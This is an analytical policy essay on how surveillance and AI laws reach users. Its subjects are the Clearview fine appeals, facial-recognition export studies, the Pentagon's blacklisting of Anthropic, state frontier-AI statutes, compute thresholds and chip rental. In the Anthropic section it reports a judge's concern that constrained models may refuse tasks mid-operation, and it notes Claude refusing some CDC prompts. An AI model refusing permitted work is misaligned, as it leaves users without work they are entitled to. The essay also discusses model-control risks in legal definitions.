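In May 2022 the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner, fined Clearview, an American company with no UK office, just over £7.5 million and ordered it to stop collecting UK residents' data and delete what it held. UK police had run 721 searches while trying the service in 2019 and 2020, but by the time of the fine all of Clearview's clients were outside the UK and the EU, and all worked in law enforcement or national security.

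The GDPR and its British version apply to a company abroad if its use of personal data is "related to" monitoring the behaviour of people in their territory. In an October 2023 judgment published by The National Archives, the First-tier Tribunal found that Clearview met this test. It reasoned that Clearview's clients were monitoring people, because a search could reveal a person's friends, job, location or arrests, and that the database existed to serve those clients. But the GDPR excludes activities outside the scope of EU law. The judges reasoned that one government should not seek to control another's activities and that foreign policing lay outside EU law, so a company's processing in the course of that policing did too. They concluded that the Commissioner had no power to fine Clearview.

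Two years later, the Upper Tribunal reversed that result in *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc* (2025). It held that the exclusion covers only activities that EU member states have reserved to themselves. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025), the tribunal found that the clause does not concern foreign states or "private bodies providing services" to them. Clearview had warned of "back door regulation" of foreign states through their suppliers. The tribunal also read "monitoring" more broadly than the first judges had, and held that it can include automated collection and sorting of data for later use, with no person watching.

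The dispute resembles the one over private contractors under the AI Act's national security exclusion. The lower tribunal extended a state's exclusion to its supplier, but the Upper Tribunal limited it to the state itself. The Upper Tribunal's approach leaves a smaller gap because it prevents a company from escaping the law by choosing its customers. It still does not bind the foreign police force that runs the search.

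Clearview appealed, and the Court of Appeal heard the case from 19 to 21 October 2026. The company argued that its technology does not monitor behaviour and that an order to delete data could end its business (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*). Privacy International, which intervened for the regulator, accepted that foreign governments are exempt but argued that a private firm cannot rely on that exemption. It also argued in writing that the appeal must fail if the judges find that Clearview itself monitors people (Rijo, 2026, *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*).

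No judgment had appeared by early December. The tribunals have so far decided only whether the regulator had jurisdiction. If Clearview loses, the First-tier Tribunal must still decide whether the notices were justified, and that decision would come more than four years after the fine.

British police who used such a facial recognition service would fall under a separate part of data protection law, written for law enforcement. The UK has one rule for its own police and, if the Upper Tribunal's ruling stands, another for suppliers that hold images of British people's faces and serve foreign police. Both apply to whoever handles the data, whether or not a product has crossed a border.

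### What the trade studies measure

*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao, Yang and Yuchtman, 2023) covers 1,636 deals in which companies sold AI products to 136 countries. Chinese companies made 201 of the facial recognition deals and American companies made 128. The paper compares the Chinese deals with Chinese exports of other advanced technologies and with American AI exports, to separate a pattern specific to surveillance from China's general strength in trade.

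One study found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to buy facial recognition from China. It found no such bias in AI imports from the United States, or in Chinese exports of other advanced technologies. These governments were especially likely to buy in years of domestic unrest, and the purchases coincided with declines in the quality of their institutions. The timing is suggestive, but the study does not show that the cameras caused the decline, because a government that is becoming more repressive might both buy cameras and weaken its courts. The study also counts deals, so a small pilot has the same weight as a national network.

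The same four economists studied domestic use in *AI-tocracy* (2023), using Chinese procurement contracts and records of local unrest. Police in places with more unrest went on to buy more facial recognition, and the purchases reduced later protest. Companies that won these contracts then developed more new software and became more likely to export. In this evidence, exports follow from domestic demand, so an export control would apply to a product that domestic police had already paid for.

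Both democracies and autocracies use spyware at home. Feldstein and Kot of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, counted at least 74 governments that had bought spyware or phone-forensics tools from commercial suppliers between 2011 and 2023. Of these, 44 were autocracies and 30 were democracies, and 56 had bought from companies based in Israel or connected to it. The count does not record whether the buyers' own export rules made any difference.

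### Whether export law should be judged by home use

One could reply that export law has a different purpose. Finland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs' *EU opens targeted consultation to evaluate Dual-Use Regulation* describes the regulation's purpose as contributing to international peace and security by preventing the spread of weapons of mass destruction. A licensing office staffed to assess centrifuge parts is poorly placed to supervise police, and the EU's trade powers would not allow it to. Foreign buyers also warrant closer scrutiny because a German court can review how German police use an interception system but can do nothing for a dissident in Baku. Refusing the export licence may be the last chance anyone in Germany has to protect that person.

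This is right about the law's powers and broadly right about its purpose, but it misses a change made in 2021. The EU regulation now makes internal repression a ground for control, so licensing officers do judge foreign policing. They consider a buyer's record before the sale, when general law at home is weakest. An equivalent home rule would need a different legal basis and a different authority, but it could use a similar procedure. An agency would apply to an independent body before buying a listed tool and explain how it intended to use it.

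Export controls might also affect domestic use indirectly. They might reduce it, because a company that loses foreign customers may have less money to develop its product, and official condemnation may embarrass domestic buyers. They might also increase it, if the company sells harder at home to replace the lost revenue. The American experience with NSO doesn't clearly support either possibility. ICE bought from a competitor instead, but the executive order came between the listing and the purchase, so ICE's choice cannot be attributed to the listing.

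The EU offers a possible test. According to SIPRI, Germany and Spain put data-retention systems, which store surveillance data for later use by police and intelligence agencies, on their national control lists, while the common EU list omits them. Researchers could compare police spending on these systems in Germany and Spain with spending in similar member states, before and after the listing. As a check, they could make the same comparison for a tool that no country listed. A fall in Germany and Spain alone would suggest that export controls restrain use at home. The evidence would be stronger if neither country had tightened its police law at the same time, since a parliament worried about surveillance might restrict both exports and police use.

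Data on domestic sales would be harder to find than the method. The Commission can report 293 authorisations for sales abroad because licence applications leave a record. A sale to the police at home needs no licence, so it leaves only a procurement notice, if the buyer publishes one, and intelligence services seldom do.

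## Can a supplier's contract fill the gap? The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

US government agencies usually need no warrant to buy personal data. Data brokers collect phone locations, browsing histories and other records, largely from apps and advertising systems, and sell them to advertisers, insurers and governments. An agency that demanded the same location history from a phone company would normally need a judge's approval. In 2025 and 2026, the AI company Anthropic tried to keep its Claude models from being used for mass surveillance of Americans through contract terms with the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The department refused the terms and then excluded the company.

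### Data that agencies buy instead of demanding

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, and courts usually read it to require a warrant. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), about bank records, and *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), about dialled phone numbers, the Supreme Court held that people lose this protection for records they hand to a company. *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) made an exception, under which the government generally needs a warrant to obtain a week or more of a person's location records from a phone company.

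In *Carpenter*, the government had compelled the company to produce the records, and agencies have argued that the ruling does not apply to data they buy. The Defense Intelligence Agency made this argument to Congress in January 2021 and said it had let staff search Americans' phone locations five times in two and a half years. The National Security Agency (NSA) later acknowledged buying records of internet traffic, including traffic entirely inside the United States.

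Four other laws restrict surveillance without clearly reaching these purchases:

- The Stored Communications Act of 1986 bars phone and internet companies from giving customer records to the government without legal process. It generally does not bind a broker that got its data from a weather app.
- The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) requires an order from a special court for wiretaps and similar monitoring inside the United States for foreign intelligence. Its Section 702 lets agencies collect foreigners' messages abroad without individual orders, including their messages with Americans. FISA regulates interception and compelled disclosure, and says little about data for sale.
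- Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan signed in 1981, governs most other intelligence collection. Agencies must handle information about Americans under procedures the attorney general approves, but they may collect publicly available information. The Defense Department's 2016 procedures include in that category anything the public can buy.
- The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 makes it a crime to use the armed forces to enforce civilian law without authority from the Constitution or Congress. A military intelligence unit that searches purchased data for foreign agents is not enforcing civilian law, and the act does not bind civilian agencies such as the FBI.

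An agency could therefore buy data on the movements of millions of Americans and have an AI model search it without clearly breaking any of these laws. A court might extend *Carpenter* to such purchases, but someone would first have to learn of one and sue.

The United States has closed the same market to some foreign buyers. Since April 2025 a Justice Department rule has barred Americans from selling sensitive personal data in bulk to China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or Venezuela, or people and companies tied to them. The thresholds for the most revealing data are low: more than 100 people's genomes, or the precise locations of more than 1,000 devices, within a year. Brokers selling to any other foreign buyer must ban resale to those countries in the contract and report suspected breaches.

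The rule exempts the official business of the US government, so a broker may sell the Pentagon a file that it may not sell to Beijing. A reason for the difference is that an American agency answers to Congress and American courts. But the rule shows that officials consider the locations of 1,000 phones dangerous if the wrong buyer gets them, and nobody applies a comparable test to an American agency before it buys the same data.

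### From usage policy to ultimatum

Defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic gave defence customers looser terms than commercial ones, allowing them to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations. The terms always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon raised no security objection to these limits at the time. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

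That autumn, as the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's internal platform, the department asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up all but the two on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. Anthropic also believed that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

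On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, the department would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that shuts a company out of sensitive systems. Hegseth said the department might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company.

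Anthropic received the formal designations on 4 March. That morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the memo justifying them, emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and said the two sides were "very close".

### Two designations and two courts

Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief that the department had acted under two statutes, which the company had to challenge in different courts. A 2010 law defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 refers to "any person" instead, which makes it easier to apply to an American company.

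#### California

On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco issued a preliminary injunction suspending the government's actions under the 2010 law. On 27 August she granted Anthropic summary judgment, a final ruling without a trial, on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had denied it a chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Anthropic did not meet the 2010 law's definition of a risk.

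Who could control the software mattered a great deal. Michael had warned in his memo that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic submitted evidence that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the department has it, and the government did not rebut this. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and was left arguing that it could not trust the company.

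Lin also pointed out that the threat to use the Defense Production Act implied that Anthropic was essential to national security, not a danger to it. The ruling blocked Trump's government-wide ban, Hegseth's order to contractors, and the designation under the 2010 law.

#### Washington

The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, heard the challenge under the 2018 law and on 8 April refused to suspend that designation. It weighed financial harm to one company against having judges manage how the department obtains AI during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The department reaffirmed the designation in June.

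On 25 September the court upheld the blacklisting by two votes to one. The majority considered it reasonable to exclude Anthropic after the company refused to let its products be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that overly constrained models might shut down unexpectedly and cause important operations to fail. The majority also rejected the retaliation claim, which Lin had accepted a month earlier. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

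Katsas's concern applies even without a remote off switch, because a model's training can also lead it to refuse a task. This had already happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, where the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts in 2025. But the Pentagon uses a separate version and, together with its cloud providers, tests each new model before approving it. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that Judge Neomi Rao, who joined the majority, called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the May hearing. If unpredictability alone justified exclusion, the Pentagon could exclude any AI supplier.

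On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On 20 November Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. No decision had appeared by early December, so the designation under the 2018 law still stands.

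Neither case could have forced the department to accept Anthropic's limits. Lin wrote that the department is free to choose its AI vendor, and ruled only on how it had treated Anthropic. The cases also did not settle whether the government may lawfully carry out the surveillance Anthropic wanted to prevent.

### Who should decide

The department's best argument is that voters can remove a president who misuses the armed forces, but not the head of a software company. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with President Trump, filed the only outside brief in Washington supporting the government. It said in a statement that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but cannot embed itself in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations".

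The argument holds whether or not Anthropic's two limits are wise. Another supplier might refuse to support a war that Congress had authorised, and a department with dozens of suppliers would have to track dozens of policies. Michael also said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had offered exceptions if officials called the company in real time, but a commander under fire could not rely on that arrangement.

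Anthropic's best argument is that a maker may say what its product is not fit for. The limit on autonomous warfare rested largely on Claude's error rate, which Anthropic is well placed to judge. Amodei accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. The company also offered to help the department move to another supplier.

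Department officials said the limit on surveillance was unnecessary because mass surveillance of Americans was already illegal. That argument is weaker for purchased data, because a clause allowing "all lawful uses" protects people only as far as the law does. If the law doesn't address bulk purchases, the clause leaves the same gap in the contract.

The clause also leaves the department to judge what is lawful, and its internal oversight has been limited. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office reported that the Pentagon's Responsible AI Working Council did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025, according to Bot Mutiny. Only three of ten authorised responsible AI posts were filled in February 2026.

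AFPI's argument is a good reason to buy from another supplier, but a much weaker one for barring contractors from any dealings with a company whose terms the department disliked. The 2010 law did not authorise such a ban.

#### Were the limits clear enough?

In February a senior administration official also objected to the wording, telling Axios that the two categories contained considerable grey area and that the department could not negotiate individual cases with a vendor.

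"Mass surveillance" has no settled meaning in American law. Analysts might buy the locations of every phone near a bombed building and have Claude look for one that also visited a foreign consulate. The search covers thousands of innocent people but serves a single investigation, and two reasonable lawyers could disagree about whether it counts. "Lethal autonomous warfare" is also hard to define. If a model ranks targets and an officer approves each in a few seconds, a person has technically decided. The Pentagon's own Directive 3000.09 avoids the problem with an even vaguer standard, requiring "appropriate levels" of human judgment.

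Anthropic's offer to grant exceptions by telephone suggests that it expected hard cases. Its critics were right that a contract needs definitions, but "all lawful uses" is also unclear as long as nobody has settled whether bulk purchases are lawful. In practice, the department would have decided what either wording meant, because Anthropic could not see how the department used its model.

### The terms other companies accepted

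Elon Musk's xAI agreed in February to "all lawful use" of its models in classified systems, according to press reports. OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of the department's break with Anthropic.

OpenAI published part of its contract. It allows use for all lawful purposes and names the laws that limit them, including the Fourth Amendment, FISA, Executive Order 12333 and the Posse Comitatus Act. For autonomous weapons, it relies on existing law and department policy on human control. OpenAI said it would keep its own safety filters, supply the models only through the cloud and involve its own cleared staff. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei dismissed the arrangement as "safety theater".

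The laws OpenAI listed leave room for the use of purchased data, and critics said the contract therefore did too. In early March OpenAI and the department added language forbidding the deliberate tracking of Americans, including with commercially acquired personal data. OpenAI also said the NSA and similar agencies could not use its services without a further agreement.

The added clause addresses the purchased-data problem more precisely than the phrase "mass surveillance" does. But words such as "deliberate" could mean that it doesn't cover surveillance of Americans whose data turn up in a search for somebody else. The public also cannot check how the clause fits with the rest of the contract, which OpenAI has not released. Still, OpenAI had accepted the principle of all lawful purposes and obtained a specific limit on a lawful or arguably lawful use, which suggests that the department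 did not object to every such limit.

### When the customer changes supplier

A contractual limit binds the customer only for that supplier's product. On 5 March the department's chief information officer ordered Claude removed from the department's systems within 180 days, and once an office has stopped using Claude, Anthropic's two prohibitions no longer apply to it. Hegseth had told the company in February that the department had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns. Similarly, after the government blacklisted NSO, Immigration and Customs Enforcement could buy spyware from Paragon instead.

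Anthropic could not have enforced the limits even while its contract was in force. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described them as purely contractual. Anthropic cannot see the department's prompts or read the risk scores recorded by the monitoring software in the government version of Claude, so it would probably have learned of a breach only from a journalist or a whistleblower. It could then have ended the contract, but it could not have switched off the copies already delivered. The people under surveillance would not normally have been able to sue either, because they were not parties to the agreement. A statutory duty on developers would at least not lapse with a sale.

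The department's response also made it riskier for suppliers to insist on limits. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, far more than the $200 million agreement. A smaller supplier that saw this might not ask for limits at all, even if Anthropic eventually wins both cases.

A supplier has more bargaining power when nobody else offers an equivalent product. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability, and gave it to selected organisations for defensive work. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported that the administration was working out how to adopt Mythos while its lawyers defended the designation. Lin cited news reports that the NSA and NASA were already deploying it. Anthropic could in principle attach conditions to such a model, but its power to do so would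 last only until a competitor caught up.

### Proposals in Congress

A statute would bind the department no matter which company it bought from. Congress mainly legislates on such matters through the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence policy bill. On 10 June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft for fiscal year 2027, which contains new rules on autonomous weapons and military AI. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the rules largely follow a bill by the Democratic senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the committee's Republican majority accepted them.

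The draft would write the review process of Directive 3000.09 into law, so that the department could no longer rewrite it alone. It would also require that:

- operators can supervise a system, intervene and stop it
- the system keeps records of how it selected targets
- the department's testing office checks that it works under realistic conditions
- the department records failures and near misses

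It would prohibit AI from deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The committee did not adopt Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to ban AI from nuclear targeting as well.

The draft is much less strict on weapons than Anthropic's limit. It permits lethal autonomous systems that pass review and urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology. The testing office may also struggle, because the Pentagon has asked Congress to cut its budget by two-thirds. The draft is less specific on domestic surveillance than the rival bills from Democratic senators, including Adam Schiff, Elissa Slotkin and Mark Kelly. The committee thus came closer to replacing Anthropic's limit on weapons than its limit on surveillance, even though purchased data is the subject that existing law covers least.

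The House passed its own version on 22 July, largely on party lines, while the Senate bill stalled, according to MeriTalk. The Senate's version was still only a committee text in mid-October, when Cooper and Burke (2026) compared the two in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*. A week later, the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, was still urging Congress to include strong guardrails on military AI. The rules could therefore change or disappear before the bill becomes law.

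Even if they survive, the provisions in a defence bill would mainly bind the Defense Department, and the FBI and immigration authorities buy data too. The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would have covered them by barring law enforcement and intelligence agencies from buying data they would otherwise need a court order to obtain, whatever software they used to search it. The House passed it in April 2024 by 219 votes to 199, but the Senate never voted on it. More recently, the House passed a bill on Section 702 without a warrant requirement, with 42 Democrats in support, according to Truthout's *42 House Democrats Join GOP in Passing Warrantless Mass Surveillance Bill*.

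## Can rules on developers, models and chips reach every use?

Anthropic's contract limits bound the Pentagon only while it used Claude. A statute that binds every large developer would still apply after a customer changed supplier, whether that customer was an army, a police force or a bank. California, New York and Illinois have passed such statutes. The EU imposes duties on makers of general-purpose AI models, and the White House has a voluntary agreement with six companies. Export controls apply further up the supply chain, to chips and occasionally to models. These rules also have scope clauses, but most define which developers, models or shipments are covered and contain little about users.

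### Five frontier AI rules side by side

The three state laws share most of their wording. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it closely tracks the Californian law, according to the law firm Cooley's briefing *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Illinois passed SB 315 that summer. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

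All three apply to a "frontier model", a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or single arithmetic steps. If a chip such as Nvidia's H100 sustains about 4 × 10^14 operations a second, a cluster of 25,000 needs nearly four months to reach the threshold. Anyone who trains such a model is a frontier developer. A "large" frontier developer also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, counting its affiliates.

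SB 53, which the legal database AGORA reproduces in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires every frontier developer to publish a short report when it releases a frontier model, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Large developers must also publish and follow a safety framework and summarise their risk assessments. The fines apply only to large developers, so a start-up that had raised billions from investors but earned little would face no fine for skipping its report.

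New York's version, *An act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), covers models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. It exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* adds a yearly independent audit from 2028. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's briefing *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, any developer whose models are accessible to people in one of these states must comply, so the laws reach nearly every major developer in the world.

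| Rule | Companies it binds | Threshold | Internal use | Government and military use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers, with most duties on large ones | More than 10^26 operations | Covered: regular risk summaries to the state | Excludes risks from "lawful activity of the federal government"; gives way to conflicting federal contracts |
| New York RAISE Act | The same, if the model has a link to New York | The same | Covered in the same way | The same exclusion, but no contract clause |
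| Illinois SB 315 | The same as California | The same | Covered in the same way | The same exclusion, but no contract clause |
| EU model duties | Makers that supply general-purpose models in the EU | More than 10^25 operations for the strictest duties | Mostly outside | Excludes AI for purely military, defence or national security purposes |
| White House Accord | Six companies that signed | None | Companies promise internal controls | Commitments concern the companies, not their customers |

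#### The EU's model duties

The EU AI Act has imposed duties on makers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. A maker must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a model generally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate text, speech, images or video.

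The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The maker of such a model must also test it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. The maker can argue against the label, and the Commission can apply it to a smaller model on other grounds, such as its number of business users.

The EU duties start when a company supplies the model to others. Under a recital, they should not apply to a model that its maker uses only for internal processes, if those processes are not essential to a product for outsiders and do not affect people's rights. A developer could therefore use a powerful model for its own research for months before the duties applied in full.

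The Act's exclusion for military and national security purposes refers to AI "systems", so a company that sells one model to both the public and an army keeps its duties for that model. A company that built a model solely for a defence ministry would probably have no such duties.

#### The White House Accord and the unpublished review

On 29 September 2026 six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The White House was considering whether to make the commitments binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

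The Accord binds companies by name, so it needs no computing threshold. A signatory's commitments can cover its small models as well as its large ones, but a company that did not sign has no obligations under the Accord, whatever the size of its models. Anthropic signed four days after a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's decision to blacklist it, so a company can take part in the government's main safety agreement while a government department treats that company as a risk.

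A second federal scheme is harder to assess. An executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary review of frontier models (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one weeks later*). Crowell & Moring note that the order set no computing threshold and left that decision to the director of the National Security Agency.

The government then declined to publish the review framework. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called that decision "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for so important a technology (Fortune, 2026). In September, a group of advocates asked the president to release the framework (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). If a scope clause is secret, a company outside the scheme may not learn where the line is, and nobody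 else can tell which models fall below it.

### What the state laws leave to Washington

The state laws exclude certain risks, but military use alone does not exclude a model. Developers must manage "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, an unsupervised cyberattack or serious crime, or a model that evades control. The definition leaves out risks from "lawful activity of the federal government". The law firm briefing *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) confirms that all three states use this exclusion.

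Suppose a large developer supplies a frontier model to the Pentagon for a classified network. SB 53 defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party, which appears to include a government department. The developer would therefore still have to publish a report, though it could redact it for national security. Its framework does not have to address what the Pentagon lawfully does with the model. The developer must tell the state if someone steals the weights and a person dies as a result, or if the model escapes control and injures someone, because neither category of incident depends on the definition of catastrophic risk.

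This exclusion is narrower than the EU's because it covers only the federal government and keeps the developer and the model under the law. A developer that sells to a state police force or a foreign army has to consider the catastrophic risks of those uses. However, the exclusion depends on the word "lawful", and the statutes do not specify who decides what is lawful. The Pentagon's "any lawful use" clause has the same weakness.

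California's SB 53 has a second gap, because it does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with the terms of a frontier developer's contract with a federal body. Suppose a developer's framework promises that every version of its model will refuse to write code for attacking power grids, and a Pentagon contract then requires a version that will write it. SB 53 normally exposes a large developer to a fine for breaking its own framework, but here the contract would prevail. A federal agency could in effect override part of a state law through the terms it writes into a purchase contract.

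New York and Illinois have no such clause. The developer would instead have to amend its framework and publish the change, with a justification, within 30 days. The public would then learn that the promise had changed, but the sale could go ahead. Federal law could still override either state's law, for example by forbidding the developer to disclose classified information.

The state laws also do not fully cover government models or surveillance. New York and Illinois define a "person" who can be a developer as an individual, a company or another nongovernmental body, so a government laboratory that trained its own model would not be a frontier developer. A model that helped an agency follow millions of people without injuring any of them would not count as a catastrophic risk under the state laws. These laws therefore do not replace the limit on mass surveillance that Anthropic sought.

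### Testing the compute threshold

Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, and many used far fewer. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed this in early December, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心.

Anthropic's figure is directly comparable with the legal threshold. SB 53 counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. A forum thread, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), notes that Anthropic's figure also includes those later stages. The models below the threshold are therefore not frontier models under any of the three state laws, however capable they are.

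Anthropic itself probably remains a frontier developer. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter in the thread, guessed that the largest models, called Mythos and Fable, used more than 10^26 operations. One model above the line is enough to make a company a frontier developer, but most of the duties apply to each frontier model separately. For the smaller models, a large developer's position is as follows:

| Duty on a large frontier developer | Does it cover a model below the threshold? |
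|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | No |
| Publish a transparency report at release | No |
| Report critical safety incidents | No, although California and Illinois encourage it |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | No |
| Hire an independent auditor each year (Illinois, from 2028) | No, because the audit checks the duties on larger models |
| Protect staff who report a catastrophic danger | Yes in California, no in Illinois; New York's act has no such duty |

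The states differ in the last row because the whistleblower part of SB 53 refers to "foundation" models, which include smaller general-purpose ones, while the Illinois act refers to "frontier" models throughout. California would protect a safety researcher who told the authorities that they believed a mid-sized model could help someone make a biological weapon. To be protected in Illinois, the same researcher would have to show that the danger came from a frontier model, or that the company had broken the act.

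If the company had never started training a model above the threshold, even the Californian protection would not apply, because it binds only frontier developers. The company could still publish safety reports for its smaller models voluntarily, as the major developers did before SB 53, but nobody could fine it for stopping.

#### Why more models may fall below the line

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. To take Nesov's guesses as an example, if a model needed 3 × 10^26 operations and new methods tripled efficiency, a developer could build an equally capable model with 10^26. The laws cover only models that used "greater than" 10^26 operations, so they would apply to the first model but not the second.

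The EU's threshold is ten times lower, so it would remain effective for longer. After one more threefold gain, the same ability would take about 3.3 × 10^25 operations, and after a second about 1.1 × 10^25, just above the EU threshold. A third gain would bring it down to 3.7 × 10^24, below the threshold. The EU could still designate the model individually, a power that no state law gives its regulator.

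Crowell & Moring report projections that about 30 models will exceed 10^26 operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, up from a handful now. These projections probably depend on outsiders' estimates of training runs, and McCandlish says people have often overestimated how much computing Anthropic's models used. If people also overestimate the computing other developers use, the laws will cover fewer models than legislators expected.

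Whether a model is covered also depends on which computing counts. A developer that uses 8 × 10^25 operations for initial training and another 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning has used 1.1 × 10^26 and has a frontier model. The state laws are less clear about an older model that writes the training data for a new one. They count computing used for changes to "a preceding foundation model", and a new model that learns from an older model's text is arguably not a changed version of it. The Commission's guidelines generally do count computing that a developer uses to produce synthetic training data.

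#### Models that never leave the company

The threshold matters most for internal use, where the public has no product to examine. In early December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published charts of the company's model progress in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). The charts include three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026, according to 机器之心. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the strongest Claude model on sale.

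Anthropic must send California summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of those models, normally every three months, but only if the models used more than 10^26 operations. Anthropic's statement about operations concerned released models, so it does not show whether those models passed that threshold. State officials keep the summaries confidential, so the public could not tell whether Anthropic had sent one.

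#### Changing the measure

From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions. It must consider whether a developer can know in advance if the law will apply, and whether outsiders can check. Developers can predict how much computing they will use because they plan their training runs, but the amount is hard for outsiders to check, as the mistaken estimates of Claude's training showed. The department can only recommend a change to the computing threshold, and the legislature would have to make it.

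In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested instead measuring how well a model predicts text after its initial training, which researchers call perplexity or pretraining loss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers this a good candidate to be one of several measures. He quotes a commentator from the evaluation group METR who thought it better than computing alone because much recent progress comes from efficiency. Kaplan replied that this measure does not capture reinforcement learning, during which a model learns much of its coding and scientific skill.

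A perplexity threshold would keep more efficient developers from escaping the rule. But a developer would learn its model's score only during or after training, when the money was already spent, and a regulator would need access to the model to confirm it. *The LLM Mirage* argued for testing weapon-related abilities directly. That would avoid the problem with reinforcement learning, but developers can learn to pass the tests.

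### Shipping a chip and renting one

The United States controls exports of advanced AI chips partly to limit which models foreign developers can build. In principle these controls cover every use, because a company without the chips cannot train a large model for an army or for a shopping site. But the licence requirement applies to moving a chip, and a developer can use a chip's computing power remotely without moving it.

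When a company in Shanghai rents chips in Virginia over the internet, no chip leaves the United States. The Commerce Department advised in 2009 and 2011 that providing computing capacity in this way is a service, not an export of the computer. Renting chips for the run of 10^26 operations described above would cost about $140 million at $2 per chip-hour. Reporters found in 2024 that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was renting Nvidia chips in the United States from the American company Oracle.

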